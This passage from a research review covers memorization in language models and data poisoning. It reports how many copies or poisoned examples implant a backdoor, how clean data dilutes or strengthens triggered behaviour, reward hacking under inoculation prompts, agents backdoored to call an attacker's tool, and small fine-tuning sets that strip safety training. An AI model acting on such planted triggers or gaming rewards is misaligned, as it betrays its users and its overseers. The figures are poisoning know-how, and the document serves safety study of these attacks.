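To test single appearances directly, Huang and colleagues inserted new passages once each while continuing Pythia's training. With 128 sequences per batch, the longest stretch that the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce averaged about 12 tokens, and it peaked 25 to 100 steps after the passage appeared. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of the same passages, the model could reproduce only about 5. It retained less with larger batches, and Pythia's original pretraining used 1,024 sequences per batch. The researchers concluded that models up to about this size are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage from one appearance. The networks that learned some random strings from a single presentation had already been trained at length on strings of the same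 format.

When text was inserted repeatedly, later Pythia checkpoints retained longer stretches of it than earlier ones, even if the text was shuffled. These checkpoints came after roughly 2, 21 and 168 billion tokens of training. Chang and colleagues found no further gain across checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, all of which had seen at least as many tokens as the last Pythia checkpoint, so the benefit of longer pretraining may well level off.

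### Repetition curves since 2025

Newer experiments control the number of copies rather than relying on the duplicates already in a corpus, and they broadly confirm the older curve for standard training. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts that each appeared 1 to 128 times. They prompted with 100 tokens and counted the next 32 as extractable if the model would produce them at least once in a thousand attempts on average. Extraction was rare after a few copies, then grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. Only 3,279 of the tested windows were extractable, or about 1% if the researchers tested ten per excerpt. The figure is low partly because of which windows they tested, since the openings of excerpts were much easier to recover than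 windows from random places.

The same study trained a second model to fill gaps. Each copy of an excerpt was cut at different points and rearranged, so the model saw the text on both sides of the gap. Extraction then grew about linearly with the number of copies. It rose more slowly at first, but at 128 copies this model recovered more short passages than the standard one. The standard model was still better at recovering long passages exactly. Training on the same text cut in different ways apparently spreads what a model retains over more partial reconstructions.

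Fine-tuning can make a model retain a text after fewer copies. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning dataset, with 1 to 50 copies of each, and trained models on it for three passes. At 10 copies, they could extract 88% of the details from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 and 64% from the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2, but almost none from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3. At 50 copies, they could extract 62% from Gemma-3.

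Different details had different numbers of copies, so the researchers repeated the test on Gemma-2 with the same 50 details at every count. Extraction rose from zero at one copy to 36% at five and 90% at ten. Repetition therefore does increase extraction, but the thresholds do not carry over to pretraining, because the planted examples made up about a tenth of the dataset and another part of it trained the models to output personal details.

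The training objective can greatly affect how many times a text must appear before a model retains it. *Apertus* (2025) describes models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained with Goldfish Loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the loss so that the model is never trained on an unbroken passage. Neither model reproduced inserted book passages even after 128 copies. Passages from the first 9 trillion tokens seemed to leave stronger traces than those from the next 3 trillion, though the developers describe this only as a potential effect. Hubble's timing runs found the reverse. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, instead encouraged memorisation with a loss that reinforces confident predictions. As they strengthened this reinforcement, the models' loss fell even on text that occurred once.

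### How the test moves the threshold

Hubble's Wikipedia passages had a detectable effect on the loss after fewer copies than exact reproduction needed. Exact reproduction is a strict test because a single wrong token fails it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, by Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), gives an example from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Greedy decoding got the first 36 tokens of an email right. The model ranked the next correct token second, so greedy decoding chose the top-ranked token instead, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. The original continuation as a whole was still more probable than the one greedy decoding produced. Sampling tokens according to the model's probabilities produced the entire passage 16.2% of the time.

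A user can prompt a model repeatedly, and a passage with about a one-in-six chance of being reproduced takes about six attempts on average. Hayes and colleagues calculated how much repeated attempts would recover from 10,000 emails in the Pile. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, greedy decoding recovered 1.3% of the emails, while unlimited attempts would recover about 9%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3% and 16%. The gap also widened with the number of copies in the training data.

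A model might produce almost anything if it gets enough attempts, so the researchers ran the same test on emails from outside the training data. They counted an email as recovered only if 500,000 attempts gave at least a 90% chance of producing it. By that standard, the model recovered 4.4% of the emails it had trained on and 0.3% of the unseen ones, so most of the extra matches reflect memorization. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses a similar method for books. It considers the 40 most probable tokens at each step, and should also miss fewer memorized passages than greedy decoding.

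Greedy decoding can also make a model appear to leak more than it does in practice. With only a few attempts, random sampling would reliably recover fewer emails than greedy decoding did with one. The decoding method can even change which model appears to leak more. Greedy decoding recovered more emails from the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model than from a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, but repeated sampling recovered more from GPT-Neo.

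A model can retain some passages from fewer copies because they contain less to learn. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, measured the complexity of passages by how many independent directions a network needs to represent them. Boilerplate from a website's privacy policy scored about 2, and a description of a lakeside town scored about 9. Among passages with fewer than ten copies, GPT-Neo models of every size reproduced the simple ones more often. Above a hundred copies, the difference almost disappeared. Carlini and colleagues found an extreme case in 2022, when passages with around 140 copies, which consisted largely of blank space, were easier to recover than passages with around 180.

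These tests measure different things, so one is a poor substitute for another. Noor and colleagues tested whether loss or exposure could predict which planted details they would be able to extract. Both scored about 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A stronger test for whether a text had been in the training data scored only 0.54.

### Facts that few documents mention

Counting copies of a string can miss documents that state the same fact in different words. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) took each question in a trivia benchmark and counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

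Common facts might be easier for other reasons, so the researchers retrained a model without the documents relevant to some of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell, which shows that the documents mattered. The count is rough, because a document can mention a person and a city without saying that the person was born there. On this evidence, ten mentions give a large model some chance of answering correctly, and more mentions keep helping well beyond that.

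Varied wording helps more than repetition. *FictionalQA* fine-tuned models on invented events, presented either as structured lists of facts or as news stories, blog posts and other documents. Models trained on the lists went through their data more times in the same number of steps, because the lists were the smaller dataset, but they improved least at answering questions about the events. However, part of the improvement from the documents may have come from learning what the invented material was like in general.

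Training on paraphrases of a text does not always teach a model its content. Hubble's models could recover personal details from reworded biographies, but when Wei and colleagues trained them on reworded questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the models could not answer the original questions. This may be because a reworded biography repeats a simple link between a person and a detail, while an exam question and its answer give the model little to connect except the wording.

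Facts seen once also have a statistical link to hallucination, a model's confident statement of something false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider facts with no pattern behind them, such as people's birthdays. Their argument uses an old estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If $N_1$ of the $N$ facts sampled for a training set appear exactly once, then

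$$P(\text{next fact is new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

If many facts appear only once in the training data, many others probably do not appear at all. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This bound applies to a pretrained model that always answers, instead of admitting that it does not know, and whose probabilities are accurate on average. It holds even if the model remembers every fact it has seen once, and the error rate will be higher if the model forgets some of them.

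### Feldman's argument for memorizing rare examples

Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that the best possible accuracy can depend on learning rare facts one at a time. The argument concerns a classifier, a program that assigns labels to examples, and has four premises.

1. Data falls into many small groups, such as photographs of one rare bird. Most groups are rare, so a large share of the training examples are the only one of their group.
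2. The label of one member usually holds for the rest of its group, and other groups do not reveal it.
3. The learner cannot tell in advance whether a lone example is a freak or the only representative of a group that will come up again.
4. Lone examples are individually unimportant but numerous enough for their groups to make up a noticeable share of future cases.

The fourth premise depends on how often a group is likely to recur, given that it turned up once among $n$ training examples. If $\alpha$ is the unknown frequency of a group, the expected value is

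$$\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

where the averages are over the frequencies that groups might have. For a typical long tail, in which the density of groups at frequency $\alpha$ is proportional to $1/\alpha$, this works out at $1/(n+1)$. If a fifth of the training examples are the only ones of their group, those groups will then supply about a fifth of future cases. A learner that ignores lone examples has to guess on all of these. To get close to the best accuracy it must fit them, including the ones that turn out to be useless, because it has no way of telling them apart.

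Feldman's argument follows from its premises, but it concerns fitting labels, which is very different from storing passages. Huang and colleagues object that the texts language models reproduce verbatim are neither rare nor noisy, so the argument cannot explain why models memorise them. The argument applies better to facts. A person's birthplace is much like the label of a small group, because one document may state it, nothing else in the corpus implies it, and many later questions may depend on it.

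Membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data, mostly fails on texts that appeared there only once. This suggests that models do not memorise most such texts. Kandpal and colleagues tried three methods and found all were close to guessing on sequences that occurred once, although the methods scored up to 0.90 on heavily repeated ones. Hubble's single copies were nearly as hard to tell from unseen text. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to study training, concludes from such results that most sequences in large-scale training leave no detectable trace.

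Membership inference can do little better than guessing on average even when a model remembers a minority of texts well. When Kandpal and colleagues set their best method to wrongly flag only 0.1% of unseen sequences, it correctly flagged about 10% of those that had occurred once in the training data, a hundred times as many as guessing would. However, they took their test sequences from text the model had generated, and a model is more likely to generate what it remembers. The proportion among all texts that occur once is therefore probably much lower. A model can also retain useful information that membership inference doesn't detect. For example, one copy of a benchmark question slightly raised Hubble's accuracy.

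Weak membership inference therefore does not refute Feldman's theorem, which is about what the best accuracy would require. A model with limited capacity may fall short of that accuracy. The poor scores on rarely mentioned facts suggest that language models do fall short, and in the way Feldman's argument predicts.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Several large language models learned the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", although nobody planted it. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri described its history in *The Conversation* in 2025. It seems to have started when software digitising two papers from the 1950s read across the columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the next. The phrase appeared again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ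 by a single dot.

The three researchers gave language models excerpts from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 regularly produced the nonsense phrase, as did the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The researchers compared public information about the models' training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. This is an inference, because the companies do not publish their training data. GPT-3 was also far larger than GPT-2, so size could explain part of the difference.

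Nobody knows how many copies of the phrase those models trained on, so the case does not establish how many are needed. The phrase was also easy to retain, because "electron microscopy" is a common term and the models had only one odd word to learn. It was easy to elicit as well, because the prompts came from the papers where the error began. By 2025 the phrase had appeared in about 22 papers, some of them possibly written with the help of a language model. If so, models may now be adding copies of the error to the text that later models train on.

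## Why the memorization and backdoor results disagree about dilution

Wei and colleagues found that a model of fixed size retained less of what they had inserted when they trained it on five times as much text. Souly and colleagues also kept model size fixed, but the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed with four times as much text. Both results may be correct, because the two experiments planted different things and tested for them differently.

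### The designs compared

| Experiment | Planted material | Amount | Dilution at fixed model size | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble, by Wei and colleagues | Identical copies of separate passages, biographies and questions | 0 to 256 copies of each text | 5-fold, at 1 and 8 billion parameters | Loss on the text, choice between candidate answers, reproduction |
| Gibberish backdoor, by Souly and colleagues | Different documents with the same trigger | 100, 250 or 500 documents in all | 4-fold, at 600 million and 2 billion parameters | Rise in perplexity after the trigger, with success above 50 |
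| Fine-tuning backdoor, by Souly and colleagues | Answers to different harmful requests with the same trigger | Varied between runs | 100-fold, at 8 billion parameters | Share of triggered harmful requests that the model answers |

In the main gibberish comparison, the models grew along with the data. Memorization did not fade either in the compute-optimal runs of Bordt and colleagues, where models and data also grew together, so the results disagree only about models of fixed size.

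The two pretraining results do not strictly contradict each other. The 2-billion-parameter gibberish model broke down after somewhere between 100 and 200 poisoned documents on all three of its corpora, a range wide enough that the number needed could have doubled without being detected. If that number grew with the square root of the corpus, fourfold dilution would double it, and Hubble's fivefold dilution would raise the number of copies needed by a factor of 2.2. Wei and colleagues would have seen that increase as clearly weaker memorization, while Souly and colleagues could have missed the doubling.

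The fine-tuning result is harder to reconcile with a square-root rule, which would require ten times as many poisoned examples after a hundredfold dilution. Souly and colleagues found that going from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples made little difference. But the added examples were all ordinary instructions. The clean examples that most resembled the poison were harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal. The researchers always used equal numbers of these and poisoned examples, so the experiment did not dilute the poison with more of them.

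### Larger models may offset larger corpora

The advantage that larger models had in Hubble may also have helped the larger models in the gibberish experiments learn the backdoor despite the extra clean data. This conjecture cannot explain the runs in which model size stayed the same.

### One shared rule or many separate texts

All 250 poisoned documents taught one rule, that gibberish follows the trigger. The text and gibberish varied between documents, so a model that produced new gibberish after the trigger in new text must have learned what the documents had in common. In Hubble, training on other book passages does little to help a model memorize a given passage. The capacity theory of Gu and colleagues also suggests that this difference matters, because it makes storage depend on how often each separate item is useful. The 250 documents count 250 times towards one rule, whereas 250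 different passages count once each.

The poisoned documents should therefore be compared with a single Hubble text that has 256 copies. In the larger corpus, 64 copies were enough for the 8-billion-parameter model's loss to separate inserted texts perfectly from unseen ones. If Wei and colleagues had used only that test, and only texts with at least 64 copies, they might have concluded that corpus size did not matter.

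The number of copies also determines how much other text a model trains on before the planted material appears again. In the fixed-size gibberish runs with 250 documents, the average gap was between 24 million and 320 million tokens. In Hubble, it was 390 million tokens for a text with 256 copies in the smaller corpus, and 125 billion for one with four copies in the larger. If dilution works mainly through forgetting, the models in the gibberish runs had little time to forget. The 13-billion-parameter model had longer gaps, of about a billion tokens, but larger models forget more slowly.

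The gibberish experiment shows that a model can combine different examples of one rule. This may explain the disagreement, but none of these studies tested that explanation by varying the number of rules taught while keeping the number of planted documents fixed.

### Clean text that never contains the trigger

Another explanation is that training on clean text cannot correct a rule about a trigger that never appears in that text. The earlier calculation for a perfect predictor supports this.

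However, this explanation would also rule out the fading that Wei and colleagues found. They removed documents that matched their inserted texts, so the clean corpus contained no competing versions of those texts either. A weaker version of the explanation may still hold, though for pretraining it is conjecture. Book passages are made of ordinary words and phrases, so training on other text keeps changing the parameters that predict them. An invented trigger has less in common with ordinary text, so those changes may leave its effect mostly intact.

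Fine-tuning provides better evidence. Contributors to a discussion of *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* on the forum LessWrong suggest that clean examples counteract a general change in behaviour but not a backdoor whose trigger they lack. An experiment by Clarke and colleagues comes close to testing this. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, then counted misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers to unrelated questions. Without a trigger, the rate was 19% to 25%. Adding 30,000 clean instructions reduced it to between 3.4% and 6.4%, around the original model's 4.8%.

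They then gave the poisoned examples a distinctive system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, and left it out of the clean examples. With the same amount of clean data, 49% to 54% of answers were misaligned when the prompt was present, and no more than 5.4% when it was absent. The prompt was an instruction to behave maliciously, which may account for part of the difference. But an arbitrary tag also worked as a trigger, with misalignment rates of 39% to 44% after training on 6,000 poisoned examples and the same clean data. In fine-tuning, clean data can therefore remove a general behaviour while leaving a triggered one in place.

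However, a rare trigger is not always necessary. Graf and colleagues planted company preferences without one, and these mostly persisted in larger corpora, although the models were also larger.

### Measures near their ceiling

A backdoor whose success rate is already close to 100% could weaken without that rate changing. The language-switching backdoors of Souly and colleagues started with almost identical success rates but faded at different speeds, so they must have differed in some way that the first measurement did not capture.

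Wei and colleagues had the same problem with two of Hubble's benchmarks, one on omitted words and one on metaphors. The models chose the right answer so reliably that accuracy could not show differences in memorization, so the researchers also reported the loss.

This can explain only part of the gibberish result. Some weakening may not show up in the final perplexities, but the point in training when each model began to break down also hardly changed, and that measure is not close to any ceiling.

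### Clean data that creates a backdoor

All these explanations assume that clean data either weakens the poison's effect or doesn't change it. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported an exception in which clean data strengthened the effect. They called it homeopathic learning, after homeopathy's pseudoscientific claim that dilution strengthens a remedy.

Their main experiment used subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of the resulting examples, which contained no German words, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German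 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name. It never did so for other names.

Extra training alone does not explain the change. Training on the same 5,000 examples for as many steps as the full mixture still gave 0%, and training on 100,000 poisoned examples with no clean ones gave at most 4%. The trigger was also essential, since when the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the rate was 0% in each of nine settings, including some where it had been above 90%.

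The effect also appeared without subliminal learning. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and the trait was answering general questions like someone from the 19th century. In another, the researchers trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that they had marked with a white patch and labelled as 7. They then tested whether the patch made the classifier misread other digits, which had never carried the patch in training. The table shows how often each trait appeared on test inputs containing the trigger.

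| Trait | Poisoned examples | Without added clean data | With added clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German, Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century answers, Qwen3-8B | 600 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reading other digits as 7, image classifier | 500 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The bird-name figures are probably too high. An AI judge scored those answers, and when a person checked 220 of a second model's answers that the judge had counted as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona.

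The most worrying experiment concerned reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a task's scoring rule without doing the task properly. Models trained on such examples sometimes become misaligned more generally. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced inoculation prompting to limit this. The training prompt explicitly requests the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it when not asked to. Clarke and colleagues tested whether the inoculation prompt could itself become a trigger.

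In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples. When all of them showed reward hacking under an inoculation prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. The researchers then replaced 776 of the examples with the original model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. Only 20% of the examples still showed reward hacking, but the misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%. One answer advised waiting after a four-year-old might have swallowed a button battery. Under the ordinary prompt, the same model's misalignment rate was 4.5%.

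This experiment kept the total number of examples and training steps fixed, so more training cannot explain the rise. The figures come from the training pass at which each run was most misaligned, which inflates them a little. Models trained only on clean examples reached 5.4%, measured the same way.

The kind of clean data mattered. With 20% of the examples still poisoned, the misalignment rate was 9.7% when general instructions replaced the clean examples and 6.0% when mathematics problems replaced them. In the number experiment, the model trained with general instructions produced no German unless some clean number lists remained in the data.

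### How the trigger gets the credit

Clarke and colleagues propose that a model could link the trait to either the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, or the trigger, because every poisoned example contains both. The task is much more prominent, so training on poisoned data alone links the trait mostly to the task. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation.

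They make this precise with ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalising large changes. Let $\theta$ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned examples, and let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the parts of it that the fit assigns to the task and the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, and leaving out random noise, the fit minimises

$$n_p(\theta-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2.$$

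The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The second is the error on the clean examples, where $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for data from the same kind of task. The last two terms penalise changes to the original model. The task is a strong signal and the trigger is a weak one, so a small change to the model is enough to link the trait to the task, and $a$ is therefore much smaller than $c$.

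At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each part is zero, which gives

$$(a+q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}} = c\,b_{\text{trig}} = n_p(\theta-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}}).$$

Solving for the share of the trait that goes to the trigger, $L=b_{\text{trig}}/\theta$, gives

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is about 0.03, and 96% of the trait goes to the task. An ordinary question does not involve continuing a list of numbers, so the trait stays hidden. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises $L$ to 0.76. Adding unrelated clean data ($q=0$) leaves $L$ at 0.03.

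Measurements inside two of the fine-tuned models fit this account. When a prompt tells the model to answer in German, its internal activity moves in a particular direction. In a model trained only on poisoned examples, activity had shifted slightly in that direction whether or not the name was present. In the model trained on the mixture, the shift was six times as large when the name was present, and small when it was not.

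The formula also suggests why the size of a pretraining corpus might not matter to a backdoor, although Clarke and colleagues do not apply it to pretraining. A huge corpus already contains ample ordinary text without the trigger, so the last term in the denominator is close to zero. What remains is

$$L\approx\frac{1}{1+c/n_p},$$

which depends on the number of poisoned documents and not on their share of the corpus.

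But the same reasoning would apply to a memorized passage, with its opening words as the trigger and $n_p$ as the number of copies. The formula would then predict that a larger corpus does not weaken memorization, which Hubble contradicts. The regression fits all the examples at once, so it leaves out training order and forgetting, and these may explain Hubble's result.

### Where the benefit of clean data ends

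Too much clean data can weaken the backdoor. With 500 poisoned examples, the German response rate peaked at 10% and 24% in two runs with 25,000 clean examples, but at 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned examples, every run peaked between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. So the same behaviour in the same model was much more sensitive to dilution near the minimum number of poisoned examples than above it. A similar difference could explain why dilution affected Hubble's texts with few copies more than a backdoor planted with 250 documents.

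Clarke and colleagues found a minimum of about one poisoned example per batch. This cannot be a general rule, because the gibberish models learned from documents that appeared in only a small fraction of their batches. Number lists written by a German-speaking model probably give a much weaker signal than a page of gibberish.

The regression leaves other results unexplained. It predicts that poisoned data alone never produces a strong backdoor, but Gemma-3-4b-it, the other language model in the study, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean ones, and with 200,000 it did so every time. The result also depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. With a simpler optimizer, the same model never learned to answer in German.

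Both language models were small, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers built the fine-tuning sets themselves. In nearly all the runs, they trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. When they trained all of Gemma's parameters, the backdoor appeared in all nine runs but later vanished in six. They did not test pretraining, where clean text is far more varied. The study shows that clean data can create a backdoor, but not that this happened in the 250-document experiment.

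Clean training can also strengthen a backdoor by rewarding it. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, fine-tuned agents on poisoned examples that taught them to call a tool under an attacker's control. After fine-tuning, the agents called it at most 0.2% of the time. After reinforcement learning with unmodified data and rewards, they called it 40% to 98% of the time on inputs like those in training and 13% to 30% of the time on others. The tool always returned correct answers, so calling it earned the agents more reward than trying to answer on their own. This mechanism does not depend on contrast with clean examples, and adding more ordinary text to a pretraining corpus would not reproduce it.

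### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would train models of the same size on different amounts of data, with both memorization texts and backdoor documents planted in each run. For example, models with 1 billion parameters could train on 10 billion, 100 billion and 1 trillion tokens, with the same planted material and batch size each time.

Hubble's method of assigning copies at random would suit both kinds of text. Some passages would appear once and others up to 1,000 times. Several backdoors, each with its own trigger, would have between 50 and 1,000 documents. Each document count would need more than one trigger, because some triggers are easier to learn than others. Clarke and colleagues trained one model on five languages, with five names as triggers. It learned all five when the names suited the languages, but only two when they were common American names.

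Two additional sets of documents would help separate the explanations. In the first, every document would have its own trigger and response, so the documents would have no rule in common. If a shared rule protects a backdoor, these associations should fade like passages that appear only once. The second set would use a trigger common in clean text. If ordinary backdoors survive because nothing in the clean text contradicts them, this backdoor should weaken as the corpus grows.

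The researchers would score every result by how much the log probability of the planted continuation rises compared with an otherwise identical model trained without it. This would show gradual weakening that a pass/fail threshold could miss. They would also have to test each model the same number of tokens after the last planted document. When 250 documents are scattered at random, the average gap between them grows from 40 million tokens in the smallest corpus to 4 billion in the largest, so a test at the end of training would allow more forgetting in the larger corpus.

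A hundredfold range of corpus sizes would leave much less room for interpretation than a fourfold or fivefold one. If the number of documents needed grows as the corpus size to the power $b$, it would rise across the hundredfold range by a factor of 4 for $b=0.3$, 10 for $b=0.5$ and 100 for $b=1$. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the largest of these runs would take about 30% of the compute of a single 13-billion-parameter gibberish run.

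## How few examples are enough in fine-tuning

Testing dataset sizes across a hundredfold range takes far less compute in fine-tuning than in pretraining. A fine-tuning run on 100,000 examples in batches of 32 takes about 3,100 gradient steps, compared with 143,000 for a full Pythia run. Each example also has more influence, contributing about 3% of the update for its batch, far more than a single document does in pretraining.

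The model has also finished pretraining, so it can already write German or explain how to do something harmful, and the examples only have to change when it does so. Each fine-tuning example is usually a request followed by an answer, as in ordinary use, and developers often compute the loss on the answer alone. Poisoned examples therefore train the model in the same format that researchers later use to test it.

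### A hundredfold more clean data

Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to implant a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model from Meta. They varied the number of clean examples between 1,000 and 100,000, running each setting five times, and found that this number had little effect on the backdoor's success.

One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, answered 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those that didn't. Its accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples fell further, to 50%. A drop in test scores would therefore not have revealed the backdoor.

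Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, but this model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains its models.

The most precise counts come from a second backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, which made the model answer English questions in German. Whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 question-and-answer pairs, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Those examples made up 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

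The largest number in that range is 1.8 times the smallest, so if the requirement grows as a power of the dataset size, the exponent can be at most $\ln 1.8/\ln 100$, or about 0.13. This is a much tighter limit than the 0.30 and 0.66 from the gibberish experiment. But it rests on only two or three runs for most settings, and one for many settings at the largest size. The clean questions were also far less varied than a pretraining corpus, and the batch size was one, so every poisoned example had its own gradient step.

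*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found a similar threshold for a backdoor that weakens refusals. Success levelled off beyond about 50 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and in Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to respond to the trigger, but mostly did not produce harmful content.

Some behaviours need fewer than fifty examples, and others need far more. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, mean success rose from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 94% with 24. Between those counts, success depended heavily on which examples the researchers happened to draw. The agent behaviour in *SilentCall* needed at least 750 examples and became common only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random seed. A threshold is therefore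 better understood as the number of examples at which success becomes likely than as a fixed cutoff.

### What the fitted formula implies

For the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo, Souly and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\text{success} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{b}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $b$ is now the number of poisoned examples. It has the same form as their pretraining formula, except that the dataset size appears in it. Taking logarithms twice gives the number needed for a success rate of $S$:

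$$b = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{\ln(n/2)}{\ln(1/S)}\right)}{\ln(1/0.9)}.$$

For 80% success, $\ln(1/S)$ is 0.223. The term $\ln(n/2)$ is 6.21 for 1,000 examples and 10.82 for 100,000, so the two requirements have the ratio

$$\frac{b_{100{,}000}}{b_{1{,}000}} = \frac{\ln(10.82/0.223)}{\ln(6.21/0.223)} = \frac{3.88}{3.33} \approx 1.17.$$

A dataset 100 times as large thus needs only about 17% more poisoned examples. The matching formula for Llama gives an increase of about 11%.

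Only the ratio is reliable, because the published constants are rounded. With those constants, the formula gives about 32 examples for the smallest dataset, fewer than the 50 to 90 that the experiments needed. But the published 0.9 could be a rounded 0.94, which would raise every count by 70%. The ratio would stay the same, because the factor that changes, $\ln(1/0.9)$, appears in both counts and cancels.

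With no poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of $2/n$, which implies that doubling the clean fine-tuning data would halve the chance of the model answering in German by accident. There is no evident reason for such an exact relationship. The formula summarises the measured curves but does not explain how the model learns.

### Learning rate and the order of the data

The learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step moves the parameters, affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. When Souly and colleagues raised GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate sixteenfold, with 1,000 examples in total, the number needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20. Llama showed the same pattern. A count such as "50 to 90" therefore applies only to particular training settings.

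The order of the training examples also mattered. All the counts so far come from datasets in which the poisoned examples were shuffled among the clean ones, so the model kept seeing them until near the end of training. In further runs on Llama, Souly and colleagues moved the poisoned examples, along with the matching refusals, to the start or the end. When the poison came at the start, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Clean data therefore weakens a backdoor in fine-tuning when it comes after the poison, even though mixing in more of it makes little difference.

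Poisoned examples placed at the end of the run worked about as well as shuffled ones, provided there were at least 100. Unexpectedly, 20 examples could implant the backdoor at the start of the run but not at the end. The clean examples that came first must have made the backdoor harder to learn. Consistent with this, fewer poisoned examples were enough at the end when the model had trained on 1,000 examples instead of 10,000. More clean pretraining had not made Pythia harder to backdoor, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for the effect.

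The two factors also interact. Many developers lower the learning rate steadily during fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues did this, poisoned examples shuffled through the training data worked as before, but those placed at the end mostly failed because the learning rate was too low by then.

Examples that directly contradict the backdoor remove it much faster than ordinary clean data. Souly and colleagues took two GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned the language switch from 90 and 180 poisoned examples, then trained both to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

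### Ten examples against safety training

Researchers knew before these experiments that very small datasets could undo safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two assistants on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, with no trigger and no clean data, going through the dataset five times. They tested the models on 330 new harmful requests and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst score.

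| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

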